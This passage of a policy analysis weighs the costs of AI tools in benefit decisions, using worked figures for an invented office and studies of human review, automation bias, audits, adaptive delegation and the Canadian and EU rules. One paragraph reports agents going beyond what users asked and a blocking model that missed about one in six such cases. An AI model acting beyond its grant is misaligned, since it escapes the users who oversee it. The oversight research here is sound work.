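The last objection concerns power, because weighing can make a self-interested choice look neutral. The result depends on figures that somebody has to choose, such as the price of a wrongful refusal, and that person often works for the organisation that wants the tool. Once the figures are added up, the total looks like a finding, and outsiders rarely have the data to challenge it. The British assessment of bank checks illustrates the risk, since it reported a net *social* value without counting the losses to claimants.

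People make many of the value judgements before they weigh costs against benefits. Ji notes that a system may represent need as a predicted cost and merit as a score, and that choosing these stand-ins involves value judgements. If the invented office defined a claimant's need as the amount officers had awarded similar people in the past, anyone whom officers had habitually underpaid would be counted as needing less.

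Australia's disability agency will write its rules under pressure to save money. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the bill responds to a need to slow the scheme's spending, which grew by 11.3% in the year to March 2026 against a government commitment of 8%. The chief executive won't necessarily choose circumstances E to H to cut costs, but a rule designed for that purpose might look the same as one designed to be accurate.

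However, a director who decides without weighing still implies a value for the harm to claimants. Rejecting the invented office's tool on instinct, while agreeing with the analyst about everyone's other gains and losses, means acting as if a wrongful refusal cost a claimant more than £6,050. Nobody can dispute that figure because it isn't written down. If a published analysis puts the cost at £1,500, a charity can bring evidence of evictions and argue for £7,500.

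For this reply to work, the charity needs both the figures and someone who has to listen. Under the Australian law, the agency must publish each proposed procedure for evaluative decisions seven days before adopting it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also promises an independent review in 2029, in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days may be enough for a disability group to spot a bad rule, but if the agency adopts it anyway, the review could be three years away.

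## What human review adds and what it costs

Many laws let software decide cases only if a person can check the result. But checking takes staff time, and a reviewer can overturn a right decision as well as a wrong one. Review can therefore leave people worse off than if the tool had decided alone.

### Pricing a review

The value of human review is the cost of the errors that reviewers correct, minus the reviewers' time, minus the cost of the right decisions they spoil. For a tool's refusals, that is:

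*c* × *W* × *R* − *N* × *t* − *s* × (*N* − *W*) × *P*

- *N* is the number of refusals that people review, and *W* is how many of them are wrong
- *c* is the catch rate
- *s* is the share of right refusals that reviewers overturn
- *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time for each refusal
- *R* and *P* are the costs of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment, as before

Suppose officers at the invented office review all 24,000 of the tool's refusals, 4,800 of which are wrong. Each review costs £20, half the cost of deciding a claim from scratch. The officers also overturn 2% of the 19,200 correct refusals, which creates 384 new wrongful payments. The reviews cost £480,000 a year and the new wrongful payments cost £384,000, so the office spends £864,000 a year however many of the tool's errors the officers catch.

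| | Office's own account | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correcting one wrongful refusal | £200 | £1,700 |
| Value of correcting all 4,800 | £0.96 million | £8.16 million |
| Cost of review | £0.86 million | £0.86 million |
| Catch rate at which review breaks even | 90% | 10.6% |
| Net value at a catch rate of 60% | −£0.29 million | +£4.03 million |

The full account leaves out what the 384 people gain from money they should not have received. If it counted those gains, the payments would be transfers, and review would break even at a catch rate of only 5.9%.

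At a catch rate of 60%, officers correct 2,880 wrongful refusals. Claimants gain £4.32 million and the office loses £0.29 million, or about £15 gained for every pound lost. A manager who had to cut the budget could still report a saving by dropping the review.

Even the 90% figure is too favorable to the office, because it assumes that everyone the tool wrongly refuses would otherwise appeal. If only one in four did, the office would save more in unpaid benefits than it would spend on reopening cases. Correcting an error would then always cost the office money, so review could not pay for itself at any catch rate.

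### When checking stops being worth it

Review costs more per corrected error as the tool gets better, because officers have to read more files to find each error. With one refusal in five wrong and officers catching 60% of the errors, the office spends about £167 of officers' time on each error they correct. If only one refusal in fifty were wrong, it would spend £1,667, nearly as much as the error costs the office and the claimant together. Allowing for the correct refusals that officers wrongly overturn, review at that catch rate is worth its cost only while more than about 3.8% of refusals are wrong.

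More time per file may still be worth the cost. Spending another £20 on each refusal would cost £480,000, which would be recovered in the full account if the catch rate rose by about six percentage points. An officer could use the extra time to ring the claimant instead of rereading the file.

The reviewer also needs a standard for overturning a refusal. On the full account, overturning a refusal is worthwhile when the chance that the claimant is entitled exceeds 37%, the same cut-off as for the original decision. On the office's own account, the cut-off is 83%, so an officer who follows it would confirm a refusal that has a 60% chance of being wrong. The catch rate therefore depends on this standard as well as on the officer's skill.

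### What happens when people and AI work together

An office that has never measured its catch rate has to start from results elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

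People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In most of the experiments, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, much as an officer does in a review.

The outcome depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI beat the people, adding them made the AI's results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

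| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, the AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 cases, and people working with the AI made 10. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or about 63%. In the hotel review task, errors rose from 27 to 31 per 100 cases, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

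That is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard, since organisations often buy a tool because it outperforms their staff. The invented office is a borderline case. Its tool is right slightly more often than its officers, but the officers wrongly refuse fewer entitled people, and they would review only refusals.

The experiments also mostly measured accuracy, speed or quality. A review that corrected 500 wrongful refusals but created 600 wrongful payments would lower the office's accuracy, yet in the full account its effect on errors would be worth £250,000 before subtracting the cost of staff time.

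Many of the pooled experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The results varied widely, and the agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern was nearly the same as before, even though almost all of the studies were new. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task.

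One reply is that the experiments gave people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 2024 data and argues that the pessimistic results may come from studies in which people never found out whether they had been right. Explanations of the AI's answers helped mainly when people could also learn how reliable the AI was. A benefits officer who confirms a refusal usually hears nothing more unless the claimant appeals, so officers may learn little from these reviews.

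### A fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested which cases are worth giving to people. They paid Americans recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each participant could search the web and earned 35 cents for a right answer, plus a chance to win $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers.

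In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. This let the researchers compare how often people were right with how often the AI alone would have been right, at each level of the AI's confidence.

When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people judged 62% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by accepting its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put the chance at 100% than when it put the chance at 50%.

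These results suggest letting the AI settle statements outside the range of 33% to 69% and having people judge the rest. This arrangement, called *selective automation*, also improved outcomes in Lehner and Yeo's simulated clinic. To predict how it and other arrangements would perform, the researchers assumed that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new people, who judged 40 statements each.

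| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest without its advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything with the AI's advice | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything, with advice reduced to three ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% | – |
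| People judge everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The first-stage figures are predictions, except people's actual score of 73.5% and the AI's own accuracy of 73.3%. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

Having people check every statement with the AI's advice was hardly better than leaving everything to the AI. Selective automation, which left only some statements to people, was better than both. In the second stage, it took about 20 seconds of human time per statement, compared with an average of 45 seconds when people judged every statement with advice. Almost all of the gain came from choosing which statements people decided and which the AI decided. Showing people the AI's advice on the statements left to them added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

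When the AI was confident, people who had its advice did worse than the AI, mostly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's advice properly would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight and were not overconfident. Training that suits one group of reviewers might therefore do little for another.

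The participants were amateurs working on a difficult task. About 65% of the statements were true, so answering "true" every time would have scored almost as well as the people working unaided. Officers who decide claims for a living should do better.

The study's accuracy measure also gives both errors equal weight, so it counts a case as most uncertain when the odds are even. In the invented office's full account, a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful payment, and the tool's best guess costs the most, £630 on average, when a claim has a 37% chance of being valid. Using the study's 33% to 69% range in a benefits office would therefore send officers too many claims that are probably valid and too few that are probably invalid. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can use other objectives, but the office would have to supply the costs.

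### When the AI gets better

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web access. They took the new model's probabilities for 5,000 statements and assumed, without testing new people, that people would respond to each probability as participants had in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
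| People judge everything with the AI's advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from selective automation over the AI alone, in points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.) With the newer model, having people judge everything would cause 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than using the AI alone. People would still have a role in about one in seven statements, but most of those would be near the edge of the range, where a person is only slightly more likely than the AI to be right.

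People may respond differently to a model they know is good, which would change these estimates. The answer key also contains mistakes. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the model's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

A small gain in accuracy can still be worthwhile where errors are expensive. If the invented office corrected an extra 0.4% of its 100,000 claims, and all of the errors were wrongful refusals, the full account would gain £680,000 before paying for the officers' time. Having officers decide 13.9% of claims at £40 each would cost £556,000, leaving a net gain of £124,000. If all the errors were wrongful payments, the office's full account would show a net loss of £156,000.

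### Giving people a reason to look

Reviewers may catch little because the arrangement gives them little reason to try. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, examine this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. An organisation gives the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the right option with probability *E* and without effort. The person has to work to find a good option, and more effort improves the chance of success.

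If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. A good AI therefore leaves the person little reason to work. A person with the final say can always act on what they find, so their reason to work is how much more they gain from their own favourite option than from the AI's.

For example, in one of the simpler versions of the paper's model, the chance that the person finds a good option equals their effort. The AI succeeds 80% of the time, and its choice is worth half as much to the person as their own favourite. The person succeeds 20% of the time when the AI has the final say and 60% of the time when the person does. If the person's favourite is worth 90% as much to the organisation as its own, the organisation gets 0.86 of the best possible result by giving the person authority and 0.84 by giving it to the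 AI. If the person's favourite is worth only 70% as much, the organisation gets 0.74 with the person in charge and 0.83 with the AI. The person's extra effort makes up for an imperfect choice only when their aims are close to the organisation's.

A better AI reduces the person's effort in both arrangements, so it can leave the organisation worse off. In the 90% case, if the AI has the final say and succeeds half the time, the organisation gets 0.73. With no AI it would get 0.90, because the person would do all the work.

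Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want what they call *unreliable* AI, a tool that is less reliable than it could be, so that people stay alert. It might even want *antagonistic* AI, whose suggestions its staff dislike, because staff will then work harder to find something better.

Deliberately weakening the tool would be a risky way to motivate benefits officers. If the invented office let its tool's rate of wrongful refusals rise from 6% to 7%, the officers would have to raise their catch rate from 60% to about 66% to keep the number of people wrongly refused the same. Also, in the model, the person gains from getting their favourite option, but an officer on a fixed salary may gain nothing from overturning a refusal, so formal authority alone may not make the officer read the file.

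Evidence is mixed on how much people's effort falls when they work with AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people put in roughly a tenth less effort overall when they saw the AI's probability, but they made worse decisions without it. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment on recruiters, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and a less precise one led to better decisions overall.

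### Two readers of the same file

A reviewer's effort does not help much if they only have evidence the tool has already used. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this using overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They assume the person doesn't notice the overlap and treats the AI's answer as an independent second opinion, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*.

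A medical example from the paper shows how much it matters that human and AI judgments are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one raises an alarm and the other's result is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both raise an alarm based on different evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both read the same blurred X-ray in the same way, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated those two alarms as independent would be far too confident that the patient had the disease.

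In the model, the person and the AI estimate an unknown number, and their loss is the square of the error. Whether the person should see the AI's answer, or should decide at all, depends on the overlap and on how much information the AI has compared with the person. If the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew at the start, the best arrangements are:

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
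|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI has up to 2.6 times the person's information | Above 2.6 times |
| 67% | AI has less than 0.67 times | 0.67 to 1.1 times | Above 1.1 times |
| 85% | AI has less than the person | Never | AI has more than the person |

In this model, when more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because counting the same evidence twice does more harm than the little new evidence does good. When the overlap is very high, having the AI advise the person is never the best option. A strong enough AI always does better alone, unless people learn to use its advice properly. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never make worse decisions because they saw the AI's answer.

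The overlap in the fact-checking experiment seems to have been low, since people's unaided assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). Two readers of the same benefits file would probably agree much more often. If the tool refuses a claim because a payslip is missing, an officer who rereads the file will find the same gap and may take the agreement as confirmation. Phoning the employer takes longer, but it gives the officer evidence the tool did not have.

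*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives conditions under which a doctor and an AI together outperform either alone, and applies them to seven clinical case studies. The gains depend on each correcting the other's errors, and can persist despite some excessive trust in the AI as long as the two make different mistakes. However, a much stronger AI can discourage people from correcting it, which the paper calls a "dominance trap".

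### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Legislators have often required human review without asking for evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

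*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as confirming a refusal over a missing payslip when the payslip is in the file. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

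London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's advice often fail to help and can make people trust wrong advice more. Green also points to an old irony of automation, that organisations bring in a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its work.

People also overrule software when they shouldn't. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the review formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate, while bad overrides raise the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If the invented office's officers overturned 10% of correct refusals instead of 2%, they would create 1,920 wrongful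 payments, and review would need a catch rate of 29% to break even on the full account.

Green's second complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence before it partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve any.

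Human review also lets leaders praise the software when it works and blame staff when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a bad facial recognition match, both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Reviewers who did catch errors

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites an exception, an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania choose which reports to investigate. Staff there overrode many of the tool's errors.

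Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also cite studies in which operators identified a system's mistakes, and they describe the research as mixed. They ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of a system, and propose four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what happens, for example by stopping a refusal letter.
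- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to see that something is wrong and what would fix it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide freely and stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to prevent the harm.

Many review schemes obviously fail one of these conditions. An officer with two minutes per file and no phone lacks epistemic access, and one who must confirm 200 refusals a day may struggle to stay attentive. An officer with a target for refusals may not have fitting intentions. We can learn little from such failures about what a well-supported reviewer could do.

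Review also doesn't have to be reliable to be worthwhile. Reviewers who miss 80% of the invented office's wrongful refusals would still produce a net gain of about £0.77 million a year on the full account. Most of the studies Green cites find that people are poor reviewers, which is compatible with a catch rate of 20%. But this argument applies to a tool the office already has, and Green's second complaint is about which tools an office will choose.

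Suppose a vendor offers the office a cheaper tool that wrongly refuses 12% of entitled people, or 9,600 a year, and otherwise performs like the first tool. Without review, it would be £4.5 million a year worse than the officers on the full account, and the office should turn it down. If managers assume that reviewers will catch 60% of the errors, the tool appears to be £4.3 million a year better than the officers, so they buy it. If reviewers catch only 20%, the tool is £2.2 million a year worse than the officers. Review still improves the result by £2.3 million a year, but claimants would have been better off if nobody had promised it, because the office would then have turned the tool down.

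Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before adopting it. The justification would have to include evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve it. Before signing a contract for the 12% tool, an office would have to show that its officers catch at least 34% of such errors, the rate at which the tool with review matches the officers.

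## Turning the analysis into a design for oversight

An office that has evidence its reviewers catch errors still has to decide which files they open, what it owes the people they miss, and when to take the tool away. The invented office can get most of the answers from figures it already has. This table compares its costs with claimants' losses from wrongful refusals, in millions of pounds a year, assuming that reviewers catch 60% of the tool's wrongful refusals:

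| Arrangement | Office | Claimants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 6.80 | 6.00 | 12.80 |
| Tool decides everything | 1.96 | 7.20 | 9.16 |
| Tool decides, officers review its refusals | 2.25 | 2.88 | 5.13 |

The office and the claimants both do better with the reviewed tool than with officers alone. Weighting claimants' losses more heavily can't reverse the ranking, because weights matter only when one side gains and the other loses.

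The reviewed tool benefits claimants at the office's expense compared with the unreviewed one, but it is the better choice for anyone who values £1 to a claimant at least as much as 7p to the office.

Claimants do better with the reviewed tool than with officers only if reviewers catch more than one in six of its wrongful refusals. The claimants' column is also an average, which can hide worse outcomes for people with irregular work. The tool wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, and if reviewers caught 60% of these errors, 800 would still be refused, compared with 500 when officers decide every claim. Officers could take back all 12,500 claims from irregular workers, but that would cost the office about £429,000 a year to prevent £450,000 of harm to those workers. Spending another £20 on each of the 4,400 refusals in this group, for instance on ringing the employer, would be cheaper. It would cost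 £88,000 and, if it raised the catch rate to 75%, would prevent the same 300 wrongful refusals.

### Which decisions officers should review

On the full account, reviewing one of the tool's refusals has an average net value of £168. Reviewing an approval loses about £14, because only one approval in 95 is wrong. So officers should review the refusals and leave ordinary approvals alone. Checking an approval is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about £3,200, so the office might send an officer any claim for several years of arrears.

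A manager who answers only for the office's own budget would review nothing, so someone else has to set the rule or pay for the reviews.

Suppose officers have time to read only half of the 24,000 refusals. If they pick files at random, they will see 2,400 wrong refusals and correct 1,440. But about 45% of the refusals of irregular workers are wrong, compared with 14% of the rest. If officers read all of the irregular workers' files first and then as many others as they can, they will correct about 1,850 in the same time.

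Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a general principle for such choices, which is to use the least oversight that still meets a quality target. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. For each kind of case, let σ be the share the tool gets right before anyone corrects it, and let α be how much of that work the tool does under supervision.
2. Supervision gets more expensive as it is concentrated, so its cost rises with α².
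3. Multiply that cost by 1/√(σ(1 − σ)), which comes from a statistical measure of how much each outcome reveals about the tool's success rate. It is lowest when the tool is right half the time.
4. Minimise the total cost, subject to the sum of α × σ reaching the target.

The solution is:

α = (λ/2) × σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

Here λ is a number that rises with the target, and a separate limit caps α according to the tool's record. The formula sets α highest for work that the tool gets right about 75% of the time. The invented office's refusals are right 80% of the time and its approvals 98.9%, so α would be about three times as high for each refusal as for each approval.

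That is the right direction, but the formula has two weaknesses. Azevedo defines α as work the tool does under supervision. Taken literally, the formula would therefore delegate less than half as much of the work the tool gets right 99% of the time as of the work where it does no better than chance. Azevedo explains that reviewers rarely find errors in strong work, which is a good reason to review that work less, but not to delegate less of it. The formula also leaves out the cost of errors. When the office's costs are included, the best plan is to review every refusal and hardly any approvals, rather than to split effort three to one.

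Azevedo also derives the smallest share of cases that people must review to reach a target:

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ) × catch rate)

If the office wants 90% of refused cases to end correctly, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they read, they must read 83% of refused cases. A 92% target requires them to read every refused case, and a higher target would require a better tool or better reviewers. The true limit is slightly below 92%, because reviewers also wrongly overturn some correct refusals.

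### Appeals and compensation

After review, the tool still refuses 1,920 entitled people a year. The office should design its appeals for them, because they bear the harm. They need to know that a program refused them and on what evidence, and their appeals need to go to an officer who hasn't already confirmed the refusal. Paying people provisionally while they appeal would reduce the harm.

The office could also afford to compensate all of them. Paying each person £1,500 would cost £2.88 million and bring the office's total to £5.13 million, which is £1.67 million less than it spends when officers decide everything.

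But the office can pay only the people it finds. If one person in four appeals, the other 1,440 get neither their benefit nor the compensation. The office could find more of them by checking other refused files for the same error whenever an appeal succeeds. If the tool misread a type of payslip, for example, staff can search for that type in minutes. With Robodebt, the Australian government instead dropped debts one at a time.

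### Starting small and knowing when to stop

All these figures are based on the tool wrongly refusing 6% of entitled people, but nobody can know the real rate before the tool has run in the office. If the rate were 20%, and the office switched over all at once and didn't notice for a year, the tool would wrongly refuse 12,000 more people than officers would, costing those people and the office £20.4 million. In a trial on 1,250 claims, it would wrongly refuse 150 more people than officers would, costing £255,000.

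If 1,000 of the claimants are entitled and the true rate is 6%, the trial will probably measure a rate between 4.5% and 7.5%. That range is just narrow enough to rule out 7.8%, the rate above which the unreviewed tool does more harm than good on the full account, so a much smaller trial would be of little use.

The office could avoid even the 150 extra refusals by first running the tool in parallel, recording its decisions while only the officers' decisions take effect. But a parallel run won't show how officers behave once they are reviewing the tool. A trial also measures only the arrangement it tests, as HMRC found when it changed its Child Benefit checks after the pilot.

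Continuing to have officers decide every case out of caution also has a monthly cost of about £380,000 to the office and £260,000 to claimants, compared with using the reviewed tool. A trial should therefore end on a date, or after a number of cases, that the office sets in advance.

The office should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, since later its managers will have savings to defend. A sudden fault is easy to spot from the number of refusals, which is normally about 460 a week. The payroll fault imagined earlier, which made the tool wrongly refuse 44% of entitled people, would raise that to about 1,050, so an automatic stop at 700 would halt the tool within five days. A slow decline is much harder to see. If wrongful refusals crept up from 6% to 7.8% of entitled people, the weekly total would rise by only 28, and a slight change in who applies could cause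 the same increase.

### Random audits

To detect slow decline, the office has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases. Appeals can't replace this sample, because they come only from people who know how to appeal and have the time.

Audits also have to measure the tool separately from its reviewers. Once officers have corrected 60% of the wrongful refusals, about 92% of the refused cases end correctly. A manager who sees only that figure may conclude that the tool no longer needs review, but without it accuracy would fall back to 80%. Azevedo calls this *masking* and argues that a tool's authority should depend on its uncorrected record. In a partly reconstructed software project, one stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. In simulations, relying on corrected results gave the system 36% too much authority.

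The remedy is to save the tool's answer before an officer starts work on the file. If the office then investigates 500 random refusals by the tool, it should find about 100 wrong ones. If reviewers had caught 60 of these, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough, because review is worth its cost on the full account at any catch rate above 10.6%.

A purely random sample would include only about 92 irregular workers, and the estimated error rate for them could be out by 10 percentage points either way. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to spread costly human checks over many measurements. Their starting point is an old rule from survey statistics:

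number of checks ∝ √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of a check)

Difficulty here means how much the human answers still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. If the office cares equally about the error rates for irregular workers and for everyone else, and has no useful prediction of which refusals are wrong, the rule assigns 294 of the 500 audits to irregular workers. The margin of error on their error rate then falls to about 6 points.

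The office won't know the difficulty beforehand, so the researchers' method learns it as the checks come in and sends each new check where it should help most. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the method was as accurate as spreading the checks evenly, with up to 4.5% fewer checks. On artificial data, the reduction reached 22.7%. The small reduction on real data suggests that an office with a few groups to audit can do nearly as well with a fixed plan.

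How often to audit depends on how fast the tool could get worse. In Azevedo's model, the time a system can run unchecked is roughly its margin above the required quality divided by its rate of decline. The unreviewed tool has a margin of 1.8 points before its wrongful refusals reach 7.8%. If wrongful refusals rose by 0.3 points a month, the margin would last six months, so a yearly audit would come too late. By the office's own account, the tool would remain the better choice for more than eight years. Azevedo tested this formula only in simulations that share its assumptions, and even there it overestimated the time by about 20%, which is a reason to audit sooner.

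### Changing the tool's authority as evidence arrives

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a dial that an organisation keeps adjusting. The decision it carries out is:

α × the AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × the fallback's recommendation

The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with a fallback method it has already validated, using a weight α that runs from 0 (ignore the AI) to 1 (follow it completely). If the AI would award a claimant £600 a month, the fallback would award £500 and α is 0.3, the organisation pays £530. It raises or lowers α according to the AI's track record, how uncertain the situation is and how much harm a mistake could do. The AI's reported confidence in its own answer should not raise α, since a system can be confidently wrong.

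Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled its recommendations directly towards the fallback did best. An organisation that expects its tool to be bad therefore has little reason to use the adaptive policy, and probably should not buy the tool.

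Averaging suits amounts of money better than yes-or-no decisions, because an office can't refuse 30% of a claim for housing. The office could instead let α be the share of claims that the tool settles, and raise it from 1% to 10% and then 50% as audit results come in. Raising α should require stronger evidence than lowering it, because claimants bear most of the harm from a mistaken increase.

### Agents that take many steps

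An AI agent is harder to oversee because it takes many steps to reach a result. An agent handling a benefit claim might search records, write to an employer, calculate the claimant's income, update the file and release the money. If it takes 40 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about a third of claims will contain at least one error.

Approving every step of 100,000 claims would take four million approvals a year, and people are unlikely to read that many carefully. Anthropic, which makes a programming agent called Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Those users aren't necessarily careless, since most requests from a good agent deserve approval. But Anthropic was worried enough about approval fatigue to offer a second model that blocks risky actions in place of many of the prompts. That model missed about one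 in six of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for.

Anthropic reported in February that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works reasonably well for programmers, who can test code and undo a change. It seems less suited to deciding claims, because a claimant can't undo a refusal.

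A benefits office could instead require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse and would hurt someone if wrong, such as stopping a payment or writing to an employer about a suspected fraud. The agent could read files and draft calculations without approval, with a log for auditors. The agent should also have access only to what the job needs. Computer security has had this rule, called *least privilege*, since the 1970s, and Azevedo presents the minimal-oversight principle as a mathematical version of it.

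It also matters where in the chain people check. A payslip misread at an early step makes every later calculation wrong, so Azevedo recommends correcting early steps before adding checks at the end. Checks that rely on the same early step can also fail together. In one of Azevedo's simulations, quality at the point where such checks met fell by 29% when their shared source failed. If an office's agent checks identity, income and household against the same wrong record, all three checks may pass without catching the error.

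### Rules that tie oversight to an assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes federal agencies complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effects of the decisions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
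| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

Each system gets a single level, even though the costs of error differ between its outputs. If the invented office's tool were at level III, officers would have to make the final decision on approvals as well as refusals. Reviewing the approvals would lose about £1 million a year and leave officers less time for the refusals. The scoring also gives an agency 15% off its impact score if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, which can move a system from level III to level II. Safeguards that exist only on paper can therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. This is close to Green's complaint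 that a promise of oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it. It treats AI that decides eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

- Article 14 requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system.
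- Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and tell people that it is involved in decisions about them.
- Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score people's credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected, the harms they risk, the plans for oversight and how people can complain.

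These duties were due to apply to benefit decisions from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 27 comes close to requiring an office to set out who would lose and how, although the office can comply without quantifying the losses. None of the three articles requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed formula.

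### Australia's aged care algorithm

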